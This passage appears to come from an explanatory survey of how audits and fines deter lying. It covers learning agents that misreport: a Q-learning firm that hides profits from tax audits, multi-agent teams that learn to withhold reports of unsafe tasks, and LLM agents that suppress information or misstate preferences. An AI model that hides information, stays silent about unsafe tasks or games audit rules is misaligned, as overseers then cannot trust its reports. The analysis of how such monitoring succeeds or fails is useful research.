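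The factory could respond only in the free-choice regime. When demand was low, it lied less often under the collaborative reward, but it mostly stayed silent instead of telling the truth. This is weak evidence that the charge changed the factory's behaviour, because there is no measure of how much the runs varied.

Shared rewards can also give a group a reason to hide things from outsiders. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) trained teams in which every agent earned the same reward for completed tasks. When an agent reported an unsafe task, the task stopped and the whole team lost its reward. After training, each agent reported about once in 80,000 opportunities.

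### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a lie earns the sender g, and an auditor catches it with probability p and imposes a fine F. If the sender keeps g, a lie earns g − pF more than the truth on average. Honesty is therefore the better choice if

pF > g

If the auditor also takes back the gain g, the expected payoff from lying is (1 − p)g − pF, so the fine F only has to exceed g(1 − p)/p to deter it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives this condition and includes any difference in cost between preparing a false report and an honest one.

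In the forecasting game from the supply-chain section, a manufacturer could gain about 1,170 per round by inflating every forecast to a trusting supplier. If an auditor inspected one forecast in ten, the fine would have to exceed 11,700 to deter inflated forecasts, more than twice the manufacturer's honest profit of 5,050. If the fine could not exceed that profit, the auditor would have to inspect at least 23% of forecasts.

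*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. By the formula, this deters them if the authorities catch one in five at the lowest fine, or one in ten at the highest. Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus up to $100, so at the maximum charge it needs to catch about 5% of those who evade a $5 toll.

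An auditor can't watch only the most tempting lie when several are possible. In the model by Das and colleagues, people who claim benefits falsely all choose the claim that pays best after allowing for the risk, so extra checks on that claim may only move them to the next best. Each audit also costs money, and the best policy may leave some people lying.

Rare audits with large fines reduce the amount of checking but make payments vary more. If the fine F equals g/p, the standard deviation of the penalty for a lie is about 4.4 times g when the audit probability p is 5%, compared with g when p is 50%. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same trade-off in payments to language-model agents. It held the agents' reports fixed, so it did not test whether more variable payments change what they report.

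When payments aren't possible, a ban can replace a fine. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), an agent caught lying is permanently excluded. Honesty is then the best strategy if the probability of an audit is at least 1/V, where V is the value of staying in. Near the end, V falls below 1, and even certain detection is no longer enough to deter lying.

### A learning firm that hides its profits

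In *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (2018), Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael trained a program to decide what share of its profit a firm should hide each year. They used Greek tax rules, with a tax rate of 24% and an audit rate of 5%. An audit could go back five years. A firm that paid promptly then owed the missing tax plus 14.4% of that tax for each year since the offence.

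The formula for fines predicts that these rules are too weak to deter evasion. At a flat audit rate of 5% a year, a hidden sum has about a 23% chance of being audited within five years, and the largest possible bill is 1.72 times the tax saved, so the expected cost is less than 40% of the gain. A program that maximized only average profit hid as much as it could, which was also the exact solution.

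More risk-averse programs generally hid less profit. Goumagias and colleagues chose one level of risk aversion to match estimates of Greek tax evasion. At that level, and with no tax amnesties, the program hid 29% of profits on average. It hid nearly all of them right after an audit covering the previous five years, when no earlier evasion was left to penalize. When firms could always pay a fee to close their old returns to audit, the program hid all profits every year. The learned misreporting thus depended closely on the expected penalty, but the tax authority followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the firm.

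### Teams that stay silent despite the fines

Audits had much less effect on the silent teams that Casheekar and Tangirala trained. These agents withheld reports rather than sending false ones, but fines should affect both behaviors in the same way. Let B be the total reward for completing the unsafe tasks, and D the total expected loss from silence when nobody reports, including fines. If D is greater than B, the team earns more when everyone reports than when everyone is silent.

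Learning may still not get it there. Suppose each task has k witnesses, who share one policy and independently stay silent with probability s. A task is completed only if all k are silent, so the team's expected reward is

B × sᵏ − D × s

With B at 1, D at 1.5 and k at 4, complete silence earns −0.5 and full reporting earns 0. But if s falls from 1 to 0.9, the reward drops to −0.69, because the team completes a third fewer tasks while the deduction for silence shrinks by only a tenth. A learner that improves by small steps therefore goes back to silence. For the first step away from silence to raise the reward, D would have to exceed k × B, which is 4 here.

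The experiments used 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. All the teams in the table started silent and faced the same audits. A run counted as a success if the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of safe ones.

| How the agents were organised | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One network per agent | 71% | 0 of 48 |
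| Witnesses of the same task in different networks | 51% | 9 of 48 |
| One shared network, with all agents acting on a single random draw | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

In the last row, the agents either all report or all stay silent, so the team never encounters the harmful case where only some report. The agents that each have their own network are the closest to independent learners, but the audits were designed for the arrangement in the third row and left most agents unaudited.

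How the audits were distributed also mattered. In a second set of runs, with witnesses in different networks, 99.98% of unsafe tasks were still completed when the audits were spread evenly. Concentrating the same budget on some groups reduced this to 57%. The audits were arranged so that one group would gain by reporting regardless of what the others did, the next would gain once the first had started reporting, and so on. Even then, few runs succeeded. Silent agents report so rarely that a typical batch of training data had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, and without one the learner can't find out what reporting earns.

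### Language models and audit rules

Language models don't always work out which reports an audit rule rewards, even when they can read the rule. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under two audit rules. The checks depended on what the model reported under the first rule but not under the second. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly suppressed information under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truth much less often.

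*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models also differ in how well they exploit rules that assign partners without payments. Under the Boston rule, which gives priority to those who rank an option first, some agents often gained by misstating their preferences. Under EADA, another rule that can reward false rankings, agents also misreported but often ended up with a worse match.
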